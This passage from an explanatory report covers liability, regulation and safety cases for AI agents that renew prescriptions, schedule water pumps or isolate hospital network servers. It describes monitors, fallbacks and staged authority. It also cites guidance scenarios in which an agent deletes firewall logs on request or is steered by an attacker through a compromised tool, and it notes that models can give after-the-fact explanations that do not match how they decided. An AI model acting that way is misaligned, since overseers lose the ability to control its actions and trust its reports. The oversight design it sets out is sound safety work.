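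Under the agreement, anyone the AI harms keeps every legal remedy against Doctronic, and the company is fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. Doctronic must also cover the licensing division's and the AI office's costs if its work leads to claims against them. The agreement does not determine whether a court would hold the company to the standard of a doctor, treat its software as a product, or do neither.

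Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello considers the contract unclear about who is accountable for injuries, TechTarget reports. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she explains that courts have not settled the question, largely because nobody has brought it to them. Stanford Law School's summary of Mello's article adds that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. Such a disclaimer might be unenforceable, but it could still discourage an injured patient from seeking a lawyer.

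Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI and that this holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor, according to Fortune (2026). The insurance would help pay a successful claim only if the policy covered it, and the company has published few details. The signed agreement doesn't require insurance, so the state could not treat a lapsed policy or a low limit as a breach of an insurance term.

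The state has more power over the pilot than over compensation. In its April reply to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that the AI office can modify or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks, while the board only advises. Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and Doctronic would then lose its protection. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, so any protection since then depends on the single extension it allows. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies with pilots. Each new pilot needs its own agreement, so who is responsible could differ from one app to the next.

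### Whether the agent is a medical device

In the US, states license doctors while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it serves health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that renews prescriptions by itself hardly fits that description. The hospital's agent might not fit it either if the doctor sees only a summary.

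The FDA has not settled the question. In January it declined to comment on the Utah pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In July ABC News carried an Associated Press story reporting that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The Insider, a Russian news site, summarised that story and added that the FDA said it had authorised no AI chatbot and intended to take a restrained approach.

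The FDA's existing guidance also fits prescribing agents poorly. Etkin and Joralemon describe two documents. One covers clearing planned updates to AI devices in advance, and the other, revised in January 2026, covers decision-support software. Both are based on the assumption that a clinician supervises the AI. If the FDA leaves prescribing agents to the states, each state will decide how closely to examine the software before patients use it. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies.

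### The same mistake in the European Union

A patient in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against the companies. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the bleed, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that the patient would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link, the court can also presume one that seems likely.

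The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the vendor, so the patient could also claim against the model maker. Neither company can exclude this liability in its terms of service, and the vendor remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. An agent already in use before the deadline falls under the previous directive, from 1985, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software.

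The new directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not delay, so drivers who lost an hour to a bad signal plan could not claim under it. The directive also leaves negligence by hospitals and doctors to each country's own law. The European Commission proposed common rules on fault in cases involving AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm by setting duties, backed by fines, for companies and the organisations that use their systems. It does not provide compensation for people who are harmed. A renewal agent would probably count as high-risk under the Act, as software that needs an outside assessment under medical-device law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for such products to 2 August 2028. After that date, the vendor must tell the hospital about the agent's known limitations,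 which should include an inability to read scans. The hospital must give the people supervising the agent the competence, authority and support they need, and it would struggle to show that it had done so for a doctor with 120 renewals an hour.

The vendor will also need a written agreement with the model maker about the information and technical access it requires. The July amendments added fines for companies that neglect this requirement. A hospital that turns a general-purpose assistant into a prescribing agent takes on the vendor's duties. The assistant's maker must then help by disclosing the assistant's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless the maker had clearly specified that customers must not turn it into a high-risk system. Such a clause in the terms of use could leave the hospital with the vendor's duties but no right to that help.

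### Traffic, water and power

The AI Act's high-risk category also includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and in critical digital infrastructure such as large data centres. The main duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned.

Under the European Union's July amendments, an agent counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An agent that serves only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

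A vendor could say that its agent retimes traffic signals to shorten journeys, and that a failure would cause only a jam because the conflict monitor prevents green lights for crossing traffic. A regulator might reply that a jam can hold up an ambulance. A pump-scheduling agent is meant to save money, but if it can let a tank run dry, it could leave a hospital without water. The classification may therefore depend on how well separate equipment limits the damage. That would give companies a reason to install a good monitor, but also to overstate how well it works.

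If a vendor put an agent on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling the same version. Agents meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A city's traffic agent could therefore run for years without having to meet these rules, and its vendor would have a reason to avoid major improvements.

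An agent that defends a hospital's network probably falls outside this category, because hospital networks aren't on the list and the preamble to the original Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Such an agent could still injure a patient by isolating the wrong server.

American rules for these services vary by sector and state. Montana has one of the few laws aimed directly at AI that controls critical infrastructure. The 2025 law requires an organisation that uses such AI to write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. The organisation does not need the state's approval before it gives the AI control.

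### Who must report an accident

If a harmful renewal comes to light, the duty to report it depends on where it happened and how the law classifies the agent.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreement | Doctronic | Monthly reports; none stated for a single injury | Only to the pilot |
| US medical-device rules | Manufacturer | Usually 30 days | Only if the agent is a device |
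| EU medical-device rules | Manufacturer | 15 days, or 10 after a death | Yes, if the agent is a device |
| EU AI Act | Vendor | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin |
| EU network-security law (NIS2) | Operator, such as a hospital | Early warning within 24 hours | Yes, for significant incidents |

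The network-security law fills part of the gap for defensive agents. It covers incidents other than attacks, so a hospital could have to report an outage if its own agent shut down its servers. Injuries from medical devices are reported under the device rules, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental-rights law. Vendors of traffic, water and power agents will report to national authorities. The EU's central AI Office supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but not these agents.

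Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to report any complaint it receives and any harmful outcome of a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient with a bleed goes to an emergency department, which has no particular reason to tell the company. If the company heard about one injury in ten, there would be a 73% chance that it heard about none of three injuries. The duty to report harm is also limited to renewals, so it doesn't expressly cover a patient who has a stroke after the agent refused to renew a blood thinner. Doctronic would have to report that case if somebody complained to it.

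Medical-device rules in the US and the EU require reports of some near misses, such as a malfunction that would probably injure someone if it happened again. The AI Act requires reports only of incidents that lead to harm. If an operator stopped a pump agent just before it emptied a tank, the Act would not require the vendor to report it, though other utilities using the same agent would benefit from knowing.

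### Making responsibility traceable

A legal right is of limited use to a patient who can't find out what happened. If the hospital's agent logs in through the doctor's account, the record will show that the doctor renewed the apixaban but not that an AI proposed it. If the agent has its own account, its actions are recorded separately, so investigators can distinguish its proposal from the doctor's approval. The hospital can also shut off that account without locking out the doctor. If several agents work together, each needs its own identity, because the agent that sent the renewal may have relied on a summary from another.

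The log must also record the agent's inputs, since the same wrong renewal can have quite different causes.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the scan | It couldn't read scans, or the hospital hadn't connected the folder | Vendor or hospital |
| The agent read the note and still recommended renewal | The model misunderstood the note, or a rule was missing | Vendor or model maker |
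| The summary mentioned the bleed and the doctor approved it within four seconds | The doctor was careless or had too many cases | Doctor or hospital |
| The model changed the week before, with no new tests | Nobody checked the update | Vendor, model maker or hospital |

Drawing these distinctions requires a log of the model version, the documents the agent opened, each action it took and exactly what the doctor saw. Asking the agent afterwards why it renewed the drug is a poor substitute, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its decision.

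*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a 2026 editorial, calls for traceability and clearly defined accountability in any system that influences medicines. In its agreement with Utah, Doctronic promises to log every decision point and make the log available for review. But the agreement exempts the AI from a state telehealth rule on keeping medical records and giving patients access to them. Federal rights of access still apply because the agreement doesn't waive federal law, but a patient might find it harder than the state would to see why the AI renewed a drug.

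The AI Act will require companies and hospitals to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months could be too short if a drug damages the kidneys slowly. It helps if the hospital keeps its own copy, because a vendor with the only copy controls the main evidence against itself.

Contracts can assign duties before anything goes wrong, such as who tests an update, who answers a pharmacist's question at night and who reports an injury. They can also shift the cost of an injury away from the party at fault. Suppose a court awards the patient $1 million and finds the vendor 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. In some US states the patient could collect the full amount from the hospital, which would then seek $600,000 from the vendor. If their contract caps what the hospital can recover at $100,000, the hospital ends up paying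 $900,000.

A cap like that weakens the vendor's reason to fix the agent. A more useful clause would require the vendor to list every kind of document the agent can't read, and the hospital to compare that list with the records it receives. In the apixaban case, the hospital would have found the problem with scans through that comparison, before the agent handled its first renewal.

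## Building the case for giving an agent more authority

The hospital's list of documents that its agent can't read would be one piece of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An operator needs one because no single kind of evidence justifies letting an agent act alone. A proof can cover a monitor but not the agent's judgement, and a record with no failures rules out only fairly common ones. In the safety case, the operator has to explain how the different kinds of evidence support the argument together and what remains uncertain.

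### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Safety cases began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A small part of one for a water tank might look like this:

- Claim: the tank will not overflow while an agent schedules the pumps.
- Evidence: a float switch stopped the pumps in 300 tests out of 300.
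- Argument: the pumps are the only way water enters the tank, and the switch cuts their power whatever the agent does.
- Doubt: the switch may have corroded since the tests.

Engineers call such a doubt a defeater, because it could defeat the claim even if all the evidence is correct. The company can answer it with more evidence, such as a monthly test, or add another switch to the design. It can also narrow the claim, for example to the first year after an inspection.

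People often leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Readers have to guess why passing certain tests means that attackers couldn't use the system in a way nobody tested.

A safety case can also support a decision short of deployment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, where managers must decide whether to fund more work. The claim is only that RobotCorp could make a case for deployment once it has built certain controls and gathered the evidence. A water company could use a similar case when deciding whether to pay for a trial.

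*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. The second kind is usually easier to support for an agent because engineers can test the constraints separately.

The University of York, where Feakins and colleagues work, has published two methods for building these cases. AMLAS covers a machine-learning component, from its safety requirements and training data to its use in service. SACE covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings, including what it should do in conditions its designers didn't plan for. AMLAS suits a demand forecaster that a water company trains on its own readings. A company that rents a general-purpose language model can't inspect the training data, so it has to rely more on SACE to assess the equipment and people around the model.

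A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a fire on a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from early design until the system is retired. That is true of good cases, but an operator can still write a bad one. Paying an outside team to look for defeaters would help more, especially if the team's fee didn't depend on whether the agent was approved.

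### What the agencies advise

The voluntary guidance on operational technology that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 advises operators to ask first whether an established tool would do the job, and to limit how much active control AI has without a person involved. It also warns that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

Operators who go ahead should test the AI on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in live service. They should set thresholds at which equipment goes back to being controlled without AI, and add the AI's possible failures to their emergency procedures, including steps for bypassing the AI. The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the OT network over ones that give an AI system lasting access to it. Such designs are easy to use with a forecasting system but harder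 with an agent, which has to send commands back into the network.

Under this advice, an agent can still schedule pumps if a separate monitor determines when they must start or stop. The agent then decides only when electricity is cheap enough to run them, whereas without the monitor every schedule would be a safety decision.

The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners covers agents built on language models, mainly in office and business systems. It names five kinds of risk and illustrates each with a scenario.

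| Kind of risk | Scenario in the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, so an attacker who takes over a minor tool it uses can approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions it checked at start-up, even after an attacker takes over one of its components |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs because someone asked it to |
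| Structural | Linked agents accept one another's errors until the whole system fails |
| Accountability | Several agents share a task, and nobody can tell which one caused a wrong payment |

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to widen their access and autonomy in stages, and to take both back after failures. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that renews prescriptions for blood thinners would not qualify as low-risk, though the agencies were writing about cybersecurity.

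The agencies present the restriction to low-risk work as temporary, lasting until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, so it doesn't rule out widening an agent's authority in stages. An operator can also make a task less risky through its design, as the monitor does for the pumps.

One of their defaults is for agents to stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. This needs care in critical services because it assumes that stopping does little harm and that someone is free to answer. Neither assumption held for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

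### Criteria and checklists for bounded authority

Thapa and colleagues, who work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, accept AI in some high-risk work as long as its authority is bounded. For safety-critical or irreversible actions, they want that authority to be limited, observable and reversible by default, with a human fallback. They propose five criteria for judging whether safeguards would work in real infrastructure:

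- Detection-to-containment latency: how long it takes to bring a problem under control after it begins.
- Explainability: whether an explanation helps an operator decide to accept, override or escalate a recommendation in the time available.
- Adversarial robustness: whether the system stays acceptably safe when attackers combine methods, such as false data and hidden instructions.
- Supply-chain risk: whether the operator knows where each model and data source came from and can quickly remove a suspect one.
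- Incident response: whether staff can isolate a faulty model, preserve the evidence and keep the service running.

The latency criterion can change where a company spends its money. If an alarm takes one minute to go off, an operator takes 20 to understand it and a manager takes 30 to approve a response, a detector that is twice as fast saves only 30 seconds. Letting the operator act without the manager's approval saves 30 minutes.

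Thapa and colleagues describe the criteria as a way to judge techniques, not a complete compliance framework. They also list staged authority as a topic for future research, so although it is a sensible proposal, it has little direct evidence yet.

AAIGF-E, a framework published in April 2026, is a checklist of 111 controls in 11 domains for AI in the bulk electric system, according to *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, its author's website. The controls correspond to existing standards, including NERC CIP, the mandatory security rules for the North American grid. The bulk system consists mainly of large power stations and high-voltage lines, so a city would have to adapt the framework for its local network.

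A checklist helps an operator notice a missing control, but showing that the controls are enough for a particular agent takes an argument. The two sets of agency guidance and the CSIRO review give no figure for how much evidence an agent needs before it moves up a level of authority.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, suggests combining the two by giving each level of autonomy an "assurance contract" that lists the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must produce, the checks it must pass and its budget. Reviewers could then check a record of the agent's actions against the contract. Al-Refai and colleagues want to go further and develop graded certification that works across industries, like the grades in aviation and car safety.

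### The cost of waiting

The main objection to this approach is that people suffer while an operator gathers evidence. Patients go without medicines because renewals are slow, and attackers can take over a network in the time it takes a person to approve a response. Thapa and colleagues call the mismatch between fast attackers and slow human approval a "tempo gap".

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what it reveals. Suppose a prescription service would prevent ten deaths a year if it worked, but had a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would instead cause 200. A state could launch it for all patients at once, or try it on a tenth of them for three months and extend it to the rest if the trial revealed no flaw.

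| First-year result | If the service works | If it has the flaw | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everywhere | 10 lives saved | 200 lost | 11 lost |
| Trial, then launch if safe | 7.75 saved | 5 lost | About 6.5 saved |

If the service works, the delay caused by the trial leads to just over two deaths. The trial is still the better choice on average unless the chance of the flaw is below about 1.1%. These figures assume the trial would reveal the flaw. A trial too small to reveal it would cause the same delay and provide little protection.

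The objection is therefore strongest against delays that produce no new information. An operator could set a deadline for each stage, after which it must extend the agent's authority, withdraw it or publish a reason for leaving it unchanged. Agents can also be useful in the meantime. For example, staff at a water company can follow an agent's advice months before the agent controls a pump.

People can make some decisions in advance for attacks that leave no time for approval. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper on defending energy systems, proposes bounded autonomy and explicit thresholds for human intervention. A hospital could begin by letting an agent isolate office computers for 30 minutes without approval, while the hospital gathers the evidence needed to trust the agent with more.

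### A worked example: pumps for a town

A town's water company wants an AI agent to schedule its pumps to run when electricity is cheap. The pumps fill a tank 10 metres deep. The water level rises one metre an hour when every pump is on and nobody is using water, and falls one metre an hour when every pump is off at peak demand. These figures are illustrative.

The company should first check whether it needs an agent. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), written for electric utilities, cites industry data in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments. If an engineer could save £50,000 a year by updating the old pump timetable and the agent would save £55,000, the agent would be worth only the extra £5,000. Here, the company finds that the agent would save £120,000.

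A separate monitor with its own level sensor provides runtime assurance. It stops the pumps at 9.5 metres and starts them at 4 metres. The lower limit allows for the pumps failing to start. An engineer would need up to two hours to reach the site and start them by hand. In that time the level could fall by two metres, leaving two metres for firefighting.

The company's main claim is that the agent can schedule the pumps between these limits without approval and without making the supply less reliable than under the updated timetable. Five smaller claims support it.

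| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tank neither overflows nor runs dry | Proof that the monitor gives the right order at every reading; tests of the pumps' response | The sensor sticks, or a main bursts |
| Fresh water reaches every home | A simulated year; pressure and chlorine readings at the far end of the network | A new housing estate raises demand |
| Outsiders can't steer the agent | Attack tests; a separate program that checks every schedule | Someone falsifies the electricity prices |
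| Staff can run the pumps without the agent | Timed drills every month | All the drills took place in good weather |
| The agent saves money | Comparison with the updated timetable on the same days | Prices were unusually variable that year |

The burst main is a serious defeater. If a burst made the level fall by three metres an hour with the pumps off, running every pump would only slow the fall to two metres an hour. From 4 metres, the tank would be empty in two hours. No pumping schedule can prevent this, so someone has to close a valve to isolate the broken pipe. The company therefore narrows its claim to exclude major bursts. It also programs the monitor to sound an alarm and take over from the agent whenever the level falls faster than one metre an hour, which gives staff more warning than waiting for the level to fall to 4 metres.

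The monitor also shortens the record the agent needs. If the agent runs the pumps for a year without letting the level fall to 4 metres, the 3/n bound allows for up to three such falls a year. If the automatic start has worked in all 300 tests, it could still fail up to 1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives at most 0.03 failures a year, or about one every 33 years. Showing this from the agent's record alone would take about 100 years. Because each bound has 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

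The multiplication is valid only if a low tank doesn't make the automatic start more likely to fail. If the agent and the monitor shared a sensor, a fault in it could cause both failures at once. Testing the start 300 times in one week would miss corrosion, so the company needs to spread some of the tests over the year.

### From shadow running to acting within limits

The company writes an assurance contract for each step. During shadow running, it tests the agent's schedules in its simulator to see how the tank would have responded.

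| Step | What the agent may do | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, three months | Produce schedules that nobody uses | The simulated level stays between 5 and 9 metres; demand forecasts are within 10% on 95% of days |
| Advise, two months | Show schedules to operators, who enter them | Operators reject fewer than one in 50 as unsafe and catch at least 18 of 20 deliberately bad ones |
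| Act after approval, two months | Load a schedule once an operator accepts it | Every command reaches the right pump on time; staff regain manual control within 15 minutes in every drill |
| Act alone at night, four months | Run the pumps from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., between 6 and 9 metres | The monitor never has to intervene; pressure and chlorine stay normal |
| Act alone at all hours | Run the pumps between the monitor's limits | A review every year, and after any intervention |

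The 20 bad schedules test the operators as well as the agent. If operators catch only 12, their approval is weak evidence that the other schedules were safe. The company would then have to give the operators more time or better information before relying on them in the next step.

The agent needs more than time in service to gain authority. If the first 11 months include no heatwave, the company can let the agent act alone in ordinary weather but require approval on days when the forecast is above 30°C. That restriction stays until an operator has checked the agent's schedules on enough hot days.

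### When the agent loses authority

The fallback is the updated timetable, which runs on the local pump controller and needs neither the agent nor the internet. Control returns to it automatically if:

- the level reaches 4 or 9.5 metres
- the level falls faster than one metre an hour
- the agent's sensor and the monitor's sensor differ by more than 0.3 metres
- the agent's data are more than 15 minutes old
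- demand forecasts are wrong by more than 10% on three days in a row
- an operator presses the manual switch

The forecast threshold is based on the size of the tank. On an ordinary day the town uses the equivalent of 12 metres of water in the tank. If the forecast is 10% too low and nobody corrects the schedule, the level ends the day 1.2 metres lower than planned. A schedule with a planned minimum of 5.5 metres would stay above 4 metres, but a 15% error would take the level down to 3.7 metres, and the monitor would have to start the pumps.

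After the fallback takes over, the agent goes back to acting only after approval until engineers have found the cause and tested the remedy, even if the alarm has cleared. This follows the advice of ASD's ACSC and its partners to restrict an agent's permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour. If the cause was a dead battery in a sensor, the agent might regain its authority in a day. If the agent had misread the price of electricity, engineers would also have to look for other inputs it might misread.

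### What to repeat after a model update

A new model weakens some of the evidence but leaves the rest intact, as does a change in the town.

| Evidence | After a new model | After a large new housing estate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof and tests of the monitor | Still valid | Recalculate the limits and repeat |
| Simulated year | Repeat | Update the simulator and repeat |
| Shadow running | Repeat for two weeks beside the old model | Repeat for two weeks |
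| Attack tests | Repeat | Still valid |
| Staff drills | Repeat if the screens or controls change | Repeat with the new limits |
| Record of acting alone | Start again | Counts for less |

The company can run the old and new models on the same 365 stored days and have engineers inspect every day when the lowest tank levels they produce differ by more than half a metre. If there are 12 such days, the engineers can study each one closely, but if there are 200, the new model is effectively a different agent and should go through all the steps again.

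A company can't build this case if the vendor changes the model without telling anyone. The contract should require notice of updates and let the company refuse them, except perhaps urgent security fixes. It should also let the company keep the old version ready, so operators can restore it if the new one behaves badly. CISA and its partners also say vendors should tell operators if they discover signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

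### Where the example fails for prescribing

The pump case relies on a sensor that shows the effect of a bad decision within minutes. For prescribing, the closest substitute is active follow-up. The service could contact a random sample of patients after 30 and 90 days and check hospital records for admissions that the drug might explain. Following 1,000 patients without finding a serious injury caused by a renewal would rule out a rate above about 0.3%, if the checks would have found every such injury. Following patients the agent refused would show whether they got their medicine elsewhere.

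Prescribing also lacks a monitor that can detect the forbidden state, because a separate program can't determine whether apixaban is still right for a patient. But the program can block every renewal for someone who has been in hospital since the last prescription. If the hospitals had shared their admission dates, this rule would have stopped the renewal in the earlier apixaban case, even though the agent couldn't read the scanned discharge note. It would also delay many harmless renewals, so the service would need doctors available to review them.

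Those doctors are part of the fallback. A pump can return to its old timetable, but a patient whose renewal the agent refuses needs a decision before the supply ends. If reviews take up to three days, patients should be able to apply at least a week before their tablets run out. An emergency refill could cover the cases that still take too long.

The steps would also have to depend on the drug involved rather than on how much time has passed. An agent might act alone on a mild skin cream while a doctor still approves every blood thinner. The shadow-running step carries over well.

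### Where it fails for network isolation

Some of the pump agent's limits have direct equivalents in computer networks. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes network agents that get only the permissions they need for the current task, can affect only a limited number of devices at once and must be able to reverse every action. They get more authority as they show that they are reliable.

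A year without a mistake is weaker evidence of reliability for a security agent than for a pump agent, because it may mean only that nobody tried to deceive the security agent. Regular exercises can provide some of the missing evidence. The hospital could hire a team to attack a copy of its network with methods the agent hasn't encountered, including attempts to make it isolate healthy machines. The agent's authority would expire after, say, three months unless it had passed a new exercise.

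A hospital also has no automatic equivalent of the tank's two-hour margin, but it can measure a margin for each machine. Suppose a drill shows that a ward can manage for 20 minutes without the server that delivers test results, because staff can telephone the laboratory instead. The hospital might then let the agent isolate that server for 10 minutes during an attack, provided that an analyst is called immediately and the agent doesn't isolate the server again without approval. If the drill shows that the ward can't manage even briefly, the agent has to ask first, and the hospital would need an analyst on duty at all hours who can answer within a minute or two.
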